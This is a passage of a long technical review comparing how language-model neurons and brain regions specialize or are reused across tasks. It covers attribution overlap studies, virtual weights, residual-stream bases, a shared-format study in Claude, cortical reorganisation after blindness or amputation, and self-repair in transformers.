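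For each task, the researchers summed each MLP neuron's scores over all the pairs the model answered correctly and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' neurons with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

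With 2,000 neurons per task, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 460 neurons, while 3.0% means that tasks in different domains share about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons would share about two. Sharing across domains is therefore small but far above chance, and even two tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons.

The pattern held in all six models. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into groups close to the original domains. The adjusted Rand index was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random one.

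To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model answered questions from another. They set each neuron to the activation it would have had on the opposite version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

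| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain, in points | Accuracy lost in other domains, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning raises the average of 25.9 points considerably. Its 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs, and many of those tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The social result is the weakest, and its difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

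The size of the effect also depends on the intervention. Giving a neuron its value from the opposite question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, the loss within formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9, though this was still about nine times the loss in other domains.

Formal reasoning fits the comparison with the brain less neatly than the other domains do. Han and colleagues match it to the multiple-demand system, which responds to nearly any difficult task. If the model's formal-reasoning neurons were a close counterpart of that system, they would also matter for hard physical and social problems, but they hardly did. The researchers acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not been tested in a scanner, so some matches between tasks and brain networks are educated guesses.

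### Is it only vocabulary?

Prompts for physical tasks mention objects and materials, while prompts for social tasks mention people and feelings, so a network that responded only to a text's topic might group the tasks in the same way. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures that ranged from simple word counts to a small model trained to detect whether sentences have similar meanings.

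| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Shared top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meanings, from a separate small model | 0.39 |
| Average word meanings | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own starting vectors for the tokens | 0.04 |

Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for each measure. The effect was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning (0.14, in standardized units) than after adjusting for any other measure (0.38 to 0.47), so some of the grouping seems to reflect what the prompts are about. None of the measures came from the middle layers of the large models, where a richer representation of the topic might explain more.

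The researchers also ran their analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Its neurons showed the split between language and everything else, but no clear separation among the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone don't make the method produce four groups. GPT-2 is a limited control, though, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question. Neurons are unlikely to form a pattern in how they influence a preference the model hardly has.

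### Interference as an explanation

If energy doesn't cause the separation, something else must. Han and colleagues suggest interference, which they think could arise in two ways.

One pressure toward specialization is interference while the model runs. To predict the last words of a detective novel, a model may need to parse the sentence, identify who had a motive and determine whether a bullet could have come through the window. These computations run over the same text, and their results would corrupt one another if they shared units.

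The other is interference during training. Suppose a neuron's activation on a text x is w · x whenever the neuron is active, and a training step on an arithmetic text x_A adds a small multiple ε of x_A to w. The neuron's activation on a text about feelings, x_B, then changes by

ε (x_A · x_B)

If a neuron responds to both arithmetic and feelings, changing it to improve arithmetic also alters how the network handles feelings, perhaps for the worse. If the neuron is silent on inputs about feelings and stays silent after the change, the network handles those inputs as before. Separate neurons for separate domains therefore let a network improve in one domain without getting worse in the other.

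This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. If it is right, abilities that a model needs at the same moment should overlap less than abilities it needs on different occasions. That fits well with superposition, in which features can share neurons with little interference if they rarely occur together. Language is necessary for everything a model reads, and it had the lowest overlap with other domains. Someone would have to measure how often the other domains occur together before this pattern could count as support.

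A simpler explanation needs no pressure towards separate domains. If most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata estimates, then different neurons will help with sums than with emotions, since the jobs differ. Tasks in the same domain would share neurons because they need some of the same jobs. On this account, domains are clusters of similar jobs, and no part of the network handles "social reasoning" as a whole.

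The resemblance to the brain is also weaker evidence of a general principle than it might seem, because language models learn from text that people wrote. The division between topics in that text may already reflect how human minds divide them. This weakens Han and colleagues' comparison to convergent evolution, as when bats and whales evolved echolocation separately.

### Studies that found less separation

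Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about three Llama models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills each question required. They then pruned each model separately for each set, deleting the weights whose removal should least affect its performance on those questions.

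The researchers analyzed modules, each one a whole weight matrix, such as the matrix that computes an MLP layer's outputs. They counted a module as important for a set of questions if most of its weights survived the pruning and the model's accuracy changed little. They combined these importance scores with the skill labels to get a profile of modules for each skill, then grouped skills with similar profiles.

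The groups barely matched the categories cognitive scientists use, such as memory, executive function and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and amount of pruning. Groups of modules did have distinct mixtures of skills, but further training of only the modules linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of random modules. Training all the modules worked best.

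Hanna and colleagues found something in between. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five "formal" tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, with five "functional" ones, such as recalling capitals or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal circuit and a functional one, which is little evidence of a separate language system. The separation was clearer when the researchers measured how well one task's circuit performed another task, on a scale where 0 means no better than a model with corrupted input and 1 means as good as the intact model. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when circuits for one kind of task were tested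 on the other kind. These scores are all low, but a clustering algorithm that used them separated the formal tasks from the functional ones.

The two measures can give conflicting results because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might share only a few connections that account for most of their effect, or many that have very little effect.

### Blocks, pruning and the age of the models

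These studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. The size of the units they measure is a strong candidate. Suppose an MLP layer has 28,672 neurons, and arithmetic relies on 300 of them while inferring emotions relies on 300 others. Someone who scores the layer as a whole will find that each task depends on about 1% of it and conclude that both use the layer equally, even though they share no neurons.

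Han and colleagues' data suggest that real models are like this. The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but each domain had largely different neurons within those layers. Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP block belonged to the circuit for every task, so the tasks look fully shared at the scale of MLP blocks.

If this is the explanation, researchers with perfect access to a network have reproduced the main problem of brain imaging by doing the adding up that a scanner does. Researchers could test this directly by adding up Han and colleagues' attribution scores within each weight matrix and repeating the clustering. If the match with the four domains fell from 0.78 to near zero, pooling alone would be enough to explain a result like Bhandari and colleagues'.

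Pruning also measures something different from attribution. It keeps any weight the model needs to answer the questions, including those it uses to read English and choose among options. Attribution subtracts most of that shared processing, because the model uses it for both prompts in a pair. Pruning keeps a far larger share of the network, too. If two tasks each kept a random 75% of the weights, the two sets would have a Jaccard index of 60%, so specialization would be hard to detect.

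The skill labels may have blurred the results further. Most questions require several skills at once, and reasoning and working memory were among the most common labels. The skills' profiles are therefore averages over many of the same sets of questions, so they will tend to look alike whatever the model does.

GPT-2's results and the partial separation in Hanna and colleagues' smaller models are consistent with the remaining possibility, that separation appears only in newer, more capable models. But age and size can't explain why Jamaa and colleagues' results differ from Han and colleagues'. Jamaa and colleagues failed to separate arithmetic from theory of mind in models that included four of the six Han and colleagues used.

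The unit of analysis can't explain everything either. The localizer studies used coordinates of the residual stream, each of which sums contributions from many neurons, so pooling might have hidden the separation there too. But Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, used these coordinates and found units that several kinds of grammatical agreement share. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used them with about a hundred stories per condition, where earlier theory-of-mind localizers had used ten, and found units that affected theory-of-mind performance. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from too few examples. Hanna and colleagues varied only the unit. They repeated their analysis with whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead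 of connections, and then with single coordinates of each component's output. Overlap between most tasks stayed low both times, but formal and functional tasks separated more clearly in the test of how well one task's circuit performs another. Coarse units therefore don't always hide specialization. But even the coordinates pool many MLP neurons, so this comparison doesn't cover the units that Han and colleagues studied.

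### Separate domains, mixed neurons

Han and colleagues found that the neurons that matter most for tasks in one domain tend to be separate from those that matter most in another. This is compatible with polysemanticity, which concerns everything that activates a single neuron.

A neuron could have unrelated triggers within one domain. If it responded both to things that float and to things that shatter, it would count as perfectly specific to physical reasoning. A neuron could also have triggers that no task in the study tested. The neuron that adds "John" to texts about password cracking and the Gospels might not appear in any of the 46 lists, and a neuron near the top of the list for subject-verb agreement might also respond to HTTP requests, which the study would not detect.

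A neuron with one clear meaning could also raise the overlap between domains. For example, a neuron that represents only negation could be important both in logic problems and in judgments about other people's feelings. Counting shared neurons therefore can't establish how many neurons are polysemantic.

Han and colleagues also measured attribution only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They could therefore have missed neurons that acted earlier, for instance by recognising "keys" as a plural when the word appeared, and those neurons may be more widely shared.

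The top 0.1% is one neuron in every 1,000, and the separation weakens as the analysis includes more neurons. The overlaps in the table are averages over the six models. The accuracy figures come from Qwen2.5-32B and weight each domain equally. The column for random sets shows the overlap expected by chance.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets | Accuracy lost within domains, in points | Accuracy lost in other domains, in points |
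|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Han and colleagues point out that larger sets of neurons overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap at the 5% level. The rest comes from neurons that contribute to several domains, each with a modest effect. Together these neurons matter a good deal, since altering the top 5% of neurons for one domain lowered the model's accuracy in the others by nearly 17 points.

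## How does a part's function depend on its connections?

An MLP neuron that matters for both arithmetic and physical reasoning adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream each time it is active. The vector's effect depends on which later components respond to it. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1990s that a brain region's contribution to a task similarly depends on which other regions it is interacting with at the time.

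### Neural context

McIntosh (2004), in *Contexts and Catalysts*, uses the term neural context for the idea that a region's function depends on its connections. Two tasks might activate the same four groups of cells but link them with different partners, so the groups would take part in a different operation in each task. A scan could show identical activity in the groups during both tasks, because a region can receive the same amount of input from different sources.

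McIntosh's main example concerns the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Volunteers heard two tones, one of which predicted a visual event, while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. Only the volunteers who noticed this connection learned to respond differently to the two tones, but the others also showed some learned improvement.

Earlier work had suggested that the medial temporal lobe is critical only for learning with awareness. In this study, its activity tracked improvement in both the aware and unaware groups, but the regions whose activity varied with it differed. They were mainly prefrontal, occipital and temporal areas of the cortex in the aware group, and a smaller set including the thalamus and basal ganglia, deep in the brain, in the unaware group.

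This is suggestive, but the connections are correlations, and the comparison is between different people. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) intervened directly by briefly silencing either the primary visual cortex or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. The subset of cells that each area affected in the other changed within a tenth of a second. When the image predicted a reward, the higher area's influence on the primary one changed even faster. The anatomy could not have changed that quickly, so the same fibres must have had different effects from moment to moment.

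### One operation or several?

Philosophers disagree about whether such findings mean that a region has several functions. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* defines atomism as the view that we can specify what a part does with little reference to the system around it, and then explain the whole system from its parts. Burnston cites Anderson's 2010 definition of a working as an example, but adds that Anderson's 2014 book moved away from it.

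Burnston instead defends contextualism, as does the philosopher Colin Klein. On this view, a part's function can change with its surroundings, but we can still say which part does what within any one context. Burnston also argues against holists, who infer from the same findings that it is a mistake to divide a complex system into functional parts.

The main objection is that a region may always perform the same operation, with results that differ because its inputs differ. For example, a region that compares two incoming signals and responds to any mismatch would detect an unexpected sound if it were connected to hearing and memory, and a slip if it were connected to a movement plan and the feeling of the moving arm. In *Context and neural function*, Barack (2024) separates a part's competence, or what it can do, from its performance on a given occasion. He argues that many apparent changes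 of function leave competence the same, but accepts that some changes in context alter it.

To settle a particular case, researchers would need to record a region's inputs and outputs in both contexts and check whether the same rule predicts the outputs in each. The medial temporal lobe study measured only blood flow, so it could not do this.

Even with perfect recordings, the rule describing a part's workings would have to be reasonably simple. Any two operations can be combined into a single rule of the form "in this context do one thing, otherwise do the other", so if such rules counted, the claim that a part's workings stay constant could never be refuted.

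### Reading and writing

An MLP neuron follows a known, fixed rule, so its competence is constant and any change in its contribution must come from outside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens, treating the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

Because the stream is a sum, a later neuron's input splits into one term for each earlier component. If an earlier neuron has activation a and output vector v, and the later neuron has input weights w, then the earlier neuron's direct contribution to the later one's input is

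a × (w · v)

Elhage and colleagues call w · v a virtual weight. The model doesn't store this number, but it acts like a connection between the two neurons, even if they are 30 layers apart.

Suppose the stream has only four numbers, and a neuron with output vector (1, 0, 2, 0) has an activation of 2. It adds (2, 0, 4, 0) to the stream. Two later neurons, P and Q, read the result.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
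| Input weights | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) | (2, 1, −1, 0) |
| Virtual weight | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 |
| Change in input | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 0 = 0 |

The write raises P's input by 3 and leaves Q's input unchanged. Q reads the first and third numbers, which both changed, but its weights make the two changes cancel.

Whether the write has any effect through P depends on everything else in the stream. If P is a ReLU neuron and the rest of its input sums to −1, the write raises its activation from 0 to 2. If the rest sums to −5, P stays at 0 with or without the write. The same neuron can therefore make the same write in two texts and affect P in only one of them. This is a form of neural context that anyone with the weights and the text can calculate.

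The calculation covers only the direct effect. Layers in between also read what was written and may add something in response. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information from the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. If they do, later layers can't read that information.

Virtual weights also differ from real connections in number. A neuron in the first layer of the largest GPT-2 model can affect about 300,000 neurons in later layers, but its output vector has only 1,600 numbers. Training can't set 300,000 connections independently by adjusting 1,600 numbers, so some will be by-products of others.

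Turner and colleagues found such by-products in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million virtual weights. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection does little damage because other contributions outweigh it. When they removed the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, the model's loss rose by only 0.01. A large virtual weight is therefore poor evidence of a function unless the two parts it joins are active in the same texts and the connection affects the output.

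### What cortical areas pass on

A cortical area can't receive everything other areas produce. McIntosh describes the brain's wiring as dense locally and sparse over long distances, so that any two areas share some connections and each has some of its own.

Even strongly linked areas pass on only part of their activity. Semedo (2018), in *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain*, studied the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. Changes in V2's activity were related to only a small subset of V1's activity patterns, which Semedo calls a communication subspace. These were not the patterns that accounted for the largest shared changes within V1.

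A model with two V1 cells shows how a large change in V1 can leave V2 unaffected while a smaller change affects it. Suppose the cells' firing rates are x₁ and x₂, and a V2 cell responds to x₁ − x₂. If both rates rise by 10 spikes per second, the V2 cell's response doesn't change. If one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, the V2 cell's input changes by 4. More generally, if V2's activity is a matrix B times V1's activity, the rank of B is the number of independent V1 patterns that V2 can respond to.

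The arithmetic is the same as for neuron Q, whose weights cancelled a change in the stream. Transformers use small subspaces too. *Talking Heads* found that two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces, which later layers read. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, a model of the visual cortex also reproduces the finding from brain data that communication between areas uses fewer dimensions than communication within one.

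Many pairs of cortical areas have no direct fibres between them, so wiring partly determines which signals an area receives, before any weights apply. In a transformer, every later layer receives the whole residual stream, and weights alone select which signals affect it. Two brain areas that never interact directly may therefore lack a connection, whereas two MLP neurons in different layers never interact directly either because their virtual weight is small or because the earlier one is inactive whenever the later one could respond.

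Bressler and McIntosh point out that connected areas of the cortex usually influence each other in both directions, so each helps create the other's context. While a transformer processes a token, later layers never change what earlier ones received. A transformer neuron's input is complete before the neuron acts, so its context is much easier to calculate than a cortical area's.

### Coordinates and rotations

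Much of the research on reuse in language models treats single coordinates of the residual stream as units. In theory these coordinates have no built-in meaning. Suppose we rotate the stream with a matrix R, so that every output vector v becomes Rv and every set of input weights w becomes Rw. A rotation preserves dot products, so

(Rw) · (Rv) = w · v

Rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with the weights that read from and write to it, leaves the virtual weights and the model's behaviour unchanged, but each coordinate then holds a mixture of the old ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any set of axes.

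MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1) have activations (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Mixing a layer's neurons by rotation therefore changes what the layer computes, although reordering them does not.

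Trained models have outlier coordinates, which can mislead localizers. The theory that the axes are arbitrary gives no reason to expect them, since it implies that any strong feature should be spread thinly over all the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 had extreme values in a typical layer. Changing the normalization step didn't remove the extreme values. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need its particular axes.

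They then trained models in which the layers computed in one set of axes and the stream carried information in another. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values appeared only in the layers' axes. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored as special. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) supported this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training a small model with plain gradient descent instead, which produced no privileged axes.

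Extreme values could be meaningless accidents of training. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether individual coordinates are meaningful. They recorded the activations of 12 language models on the same 627 sentences. For each unit in another model, or each voxel in the language regions of human readers, they found the single coordinate that matched it best, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not change the correlations.

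| What the coordinates were matched to | Correlation with original axes | Correlation after random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Voxels, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Voxels, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small, but all 12 models matched the voxels less well after rotation in both sets of sentences. The original axes also matched linguistic properties, such as grammatical correctness, better than random ones did. But an optimized rotation matched other models and linguistic properties much better than the original axes did. In a separate set of models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training.

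De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a coordinate may get its preferences from a few MLP neurons that contribute most of its value. Their result gives some support to studies that localize functions in single coordinates, but few of those studies meet the standard it sets by showing that a coordinate does better than a random direction.

### When the route depends on the text

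Two steps in a transformer prevent researchers from reading every connection off the weights. The first is attention. If a head moves information from one token to another, an earlier neuron's contribution to a later one becomes

A × a × (w · Mv)

where M is a fixed matrix that combines how the head reads and how it writes, and A is the attention the later token pays to the earlier one. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper stresses that these two parts are separable. The weights fix what the head would copy, but A depends on the text. If a × (w · Mv) is 3, the contribution is 2.7 when A is 0.9 and 0.15 when A is 0.05.

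The second step is normalization, which divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. A write that would otherwise raise a neuron's input by 3 raises it by 0.3 if the divisor is 10 and by 0.1 if the divisor is 30. All the writes at that token shrink by the same factor, so normalization changes the strengths of connections but not their relative strengths.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues deal with both steps by running the model on one prompt and then holding the attention weights and divisors at the values they had. The direct connections between features then become simple sums, which they can trace. In one example, the prompt gave the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" seemed to contribute almost nothing. Ameisen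 and colleagues think it mainly affected where the model directed its attention. Their method can't show this because it traces what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it.

This gap is the closest thing in a transformer to the shifting partnerships that McIntosh describes. A head can connect the same two neurons strongly in one sentence and hardly at all in the next, with no change in any weight. Researchers can observe every value of A and calculate A from the stream for any given text, but they lack a short description of how A depends on context in all cases.

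### A shared format inside Claude

Global workspace theory is an account of how the brain makes information widely available. It proposes that many specialized processes run in parallel, mostly in isolation, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can use. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens assigns each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the stream.

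The experiment most relevant to reuse tested whether one written vector could serve several purposes. The researchers gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and replaced the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" in each. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Each later process used the same vector differently, much as each of Anderson's workings serves many uses.

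Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, mostly because the direction for the original word was already weak. The model may store numbers in some other form, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them.

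A second experiment tested whether a model uses the information it represents. While the model read Spanish passages, the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had found "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so a researcher who recorded only activity would have concluded that the model used the same representation in both.

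Gurnee and colleagues also found that the next MLP layer amplified these directions roughly ten times as much as random ones, but did not particularly amplify the output vectors of single neurons. Some of this may follow from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on later layers. A small set of attention heads copied the directions between tokens. Switching those heads off reduced how often the model reported a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%, but changed its top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. McIntosh warned that a brain region can be essential to an ability because it relays information, and these heads seem to be a similar case.

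Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, see several close similarities to the human workspace. Both neuroscientists helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, so their judgment carries weight. But they discussed the work with one of its researchers while it was under way, and some of the experiments were run to answer their questions.

The workspace in a transformer resembles the one in the brain mostly in what it does. The theory of the brain's workspace relies on long-range connections and on loops that sustain activity, and a transformer has no such loops while it processes a token. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialist processes feeding the transformer's workspace. A transformer can use attention to retrieve what it represented at any earlier token, while human working memory fades within seconds.

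The lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token. It also doesn't explain how information gets into the shared format. When the model had to wrap lines of text at a certain width, it was evidently counting characters, but the count appeared in the lens only when someone asked for it. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that selects which information enters the shared format.

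## Do learning and recovery from damage make brain evidence a poor guide?

Experience and injury keep changing the connections in a brain, so the brain that researchers test may differ from the one they want to explain. A transformer's weights stay fixed after training, which should make evidence from removing its parts much easier to interpret, although the remaining parts still compensate for the missing ones while the model processes a single text.

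### Testing a brain that has already changed

If a stroke destroys region A and the patient can no longer name objects, A presumably helps with naming. This inference assumes that the rest of the brain works as it did before the stroke, which is rarely true.

*A Narrative Review of Stroke of Cortical Hand Knob Area* (2024) describes two people whose strokes damaged the part of motor cortex that controls the hand. Their hand movement improved over several months, and brain scans linked the improvement to activity in sensory cortex. A researcher who studied them only after they recovered might conclude that the hand area had never mattered much, or that sensory cortex normally moves the hand.

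A lesion can also disturb tissue that it doesn't touch. A healthy region that loses much of its input may work poorly for days or months, which neurologists call diaschisis. Suppose that region A sends signals to region B, which handles speech. Damage to A could impair speech for a while even if A normally does something else. An early test would make A seem to handle speech as well as its normal function, but a test after B had recovered might not. This error is separate from the damage that strokes do to neighbouring tissue, since B could be on the other side of the brain.

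Even in a healthy mouse, many cells gain or lose their response to a task over several weeks, although the animal performs the task as well as ever. This change, called representational drift, can produce false evidence of mixing. If an experimenter tests one task in the first week and another in the fourth, a cell that changed its role in between would appear to serve both. Testing both tasks on the same day avoids the problem. Transformer neurons don't drift, so researchers can combine results from tests run years apart if they use the same version of the model.

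### Visual cortex without sight

The best-known evidence that cortex can take on new functions comes from people who have been blind since birth or early childhood. Their visual cortex responds when they read Braille. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which this cortex also responded to spoken language, arithmetic and tasks that need mental control. The responses are stronger for sentences with more complex grammar, and greater activity correlates with better performance on grammar tasks.

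The activity may also matter for behaviour. In one experiment, blind people reading Braille made twice as many errors when magnetic pulses disrupted the back of the brain as they did with sham pulses.

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that such findings mostly reveal abilities the tissue already had. They would accept that a region has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, it performs a computation it doesn't perform in a typical brain, and the change affects behaviour. Many famous cases meet only one or two of these three conditions.

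In the Braille experiment, for example, disrupting visual cortex impaired reading more than disrupting the area that receives touch from the reading hand. Makin and Krakauer find this suspicious, since visual cortex could hardly matter more for touch than the touch area itself. The magnetic pulses used to disrupt these areas also affect the brain beyond where the experimenter aims them.

After sighted adults learned Braille, their visual word form area, which normally responds to print, also responded to Braille they read by touch. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains* (2025) reports that another area at the back of the brain became more active during the first week of lessons. A week is probably too short for the brain to build new long-range pathways, so some route from touch to these areas must already have existed.

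In cats born deaf, a patch of auditory cortex that normally locates sounds seems to keep its role in locating things but use visual input instead. These cats locate objects at the edge of their vision better than hearing cats do. When researchers temporarily cooled the patch, the deaf cats lost this advantage, while hearing cats saw as well as before.

The strongest evidence that a cortical area can take on a new function comes from an experiment in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The auditory cortex developed a map of the angles of visual edges, like the one in visual cortex, and destroying the auditory cortex greatly reduced the animals' ability to detect light through the rewired pathway. Makin and Krakauer reply that the animals only had to detect light, which didn't require the map. The auditory cortex may have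 applied its usual signal detection to a new signal.

### Before and after an amputation

Most of these studies compare people who lost a sense or a limb with people who didn't, so they can't show what a particular brain was like before the loss. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of three adults before a planned amputation and again afterwards, for up to five years in one case.

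Older studies had suggested that the face takes over the cortex of a missing hand. In these three people, the area that responded to lip movements did not expand into the hand area. When they tried to move their missing fingers, the hand area responded much as it had before surgery. The researchers trained a program to recognise finger movements from scans made before the amputation, then tested it on scans of phantom finger movements. At the final scans it was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time, above chance for all three.

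Schone and colleagues attribute the earlier result partly to how researchers mapped the cortex. They moved or touched the remaining body parts and assigned each patch of cortex to whichever part produced the strongest response. Because the hand wasn't tested, a patch that responded only weakly to the lips would still be assigned to them. Three cases can't rule out remapping in other people, though, and other researchers have reported it in children.

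### Did the region get a new function?

Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they doubt that stronger responses to old inputs can explain why visual cortex in blind people is sensitive to grammar or to the difficulty of a sum. Locating a sound may need the same computation as locating a light, whereas it is harder to say what computation vision and grammar share.

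Part of the disagreement comes from using sighted adults as the starting point. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (2026) compared resting scans of 30 blind adults, 50 sighted adults and 475 infants. In blind adults, visual cortex was linked more strongly to prefrontal areas involved in higher cognition than to areas for hearing, touch and movement. Sighted adults showed the reverse. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, so seeing seems to weaken the prefrontal link that blind people keep. The infants' primary visual cortex fell between the two adult groups.

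This supports Makin and Krakauer on the first condition, because the input from prefrontal areas may not be new. It also weakens the idea that a sighted adult's visual cortex has the same hidden abilities as a blind adult's, since the two cortices have different connections by adulthood.

The dispute affects what counts as cortical reuse. For Anderson, a new use is reuse only if the circuit's working stays the same. If Makin and Krakauer are right, the deaf cats are a good example of reuse in his sense, as are many supposed changes of function. If visual cortex in blind people really processes grammar, either its working has changed or that working is far more general than anyone has described. In that case, the finding would be weak evidence about which tasks share tissue in sighted people.

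### Compensation within one pass

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a kind of recovery in transformers that needs no plasticity. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt. They then measured the change in the model's score for its preferred next word. This score, called a logit, determines the word's probability.

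The score fell by less than the removed layer had contributed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. Chinchilla's developers had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching networks to compensate.

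Compensation can happen in one pass because each layer computes its output from whatever is in the residual stream:

1. The missing part no longer adds its vector, so every later layer reads a different stream.
2. Later heads and neurons respond to that changed stream. Some had been opposing the missing part's output and now oppose it less. Others had been nearly silent and now add something of their own.
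3. Removing a part often makes the stream smaller, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains.

Suppose a head adds 2 units to the score of the correct word. A later neuron partly offsets this, a backup head adds nothing while the first head is working, and the other parts together contribute 9.6 units.

| Contribution to the correct word's score | Intact | Head removed |
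|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Opposing neuron | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Backup head | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Sum | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Extra from the smaller divisor (5%) | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Final score | 11.1 | 10.5 |

Removing a head worth 2 units lowers the score by only 0.6. The opposing neuron gives back 0.4, the backup head 0.5 and normalization 0.5. In general, if the divisor changes from S to S′, then

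change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the sum

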